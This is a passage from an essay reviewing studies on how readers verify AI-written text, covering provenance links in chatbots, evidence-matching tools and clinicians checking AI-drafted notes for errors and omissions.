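Links let a reader see where a statement came from without searching for it. Suppose a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchases before checkout. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the calculation when the reader points at the figure. Of all mobile visitors from South Africa, 67.3% put something in their cart and 36% reached checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points. The reader can see that the 31.3% is a share of all those visitors, not just of those who put something in their cart.

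Law and colleagues tested the links in two online experiments with 90 people each. In one, people rated correct claims as more accurate with links than with no explanation. In the other, they rated wrong claims as less accurate with links than with program code or no explanation. Good trust calibration requires both effects, although people only rated the claims and didn't have to act on them.

Links to long documents are harder to use. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers at NASA edited AI-written text about scientific papers. They did one task with ordinary citations and another with a tool that matched each claim to its evidence and listed claims the AI had left out. They trusted the language model less when they used the tool (3.7 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale), but changed the text no more than they did with ordinary citations. They also found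 the tool harder to use, and more than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes. The study measured how much text people changed, so it can't show whether they corrected more errors.

Letting readers open the evidence for a claim in small steps may help them revise AI-written text. In a lab study for *Attribution Gradients* (2025), readers who could do this revised AI-written claims substantially better than people using an ordinary tool for questioning papers, with about the same effort.

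The greatest danger is that readers take a link as proof. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people often didn't open the links and other research in which sources made people more confident in the answers. A link may also lead to a page that doesn't support the statement, as some did in the EBU study. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) objects that links give access to the source without showing which statements are doubtful. Most links also don't help readers find omissions, because they start from something the text contains.

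### Reviewers who know the source

A doctor who was in the consultation can notice a missing fact without going back to the source, as can a Norwegian reporter checking a summary of their own article. But a clinical note takes longer to check than a news summary. At 4.5 minutes a note, a GP who sees 26 patients a day would spend almost two hours checking notes, though writing them by hand could take even longer.

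Experience with the subject may also matter. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes with AI drafts. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed this, and the least experienced left it in. One case can't establish a pattern, but it fits the studies in which experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. The drafts also left out six items. When the same physicians wrote notes by hand, they omitted those items 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant.

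The main objection is that memory fades and can mislead. A doctor who remembers a patient's allergy might not notice that the note leaves it out, because the note makes sense to someone who already knows. The doctor also can't correct what they never knew, such as a question that an interpreter failed to pass on. Reviewing the note soon after the consultation should help with forgetting, and a list of facts from the transcript could help with the other two problems.

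As with the summaries at *Bergens Tidende*, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from knowing the source. A hospital could test this by planting errors in a set of notes and giving each note to both the doctor who held the consultation and a colleague who has only the transcript.
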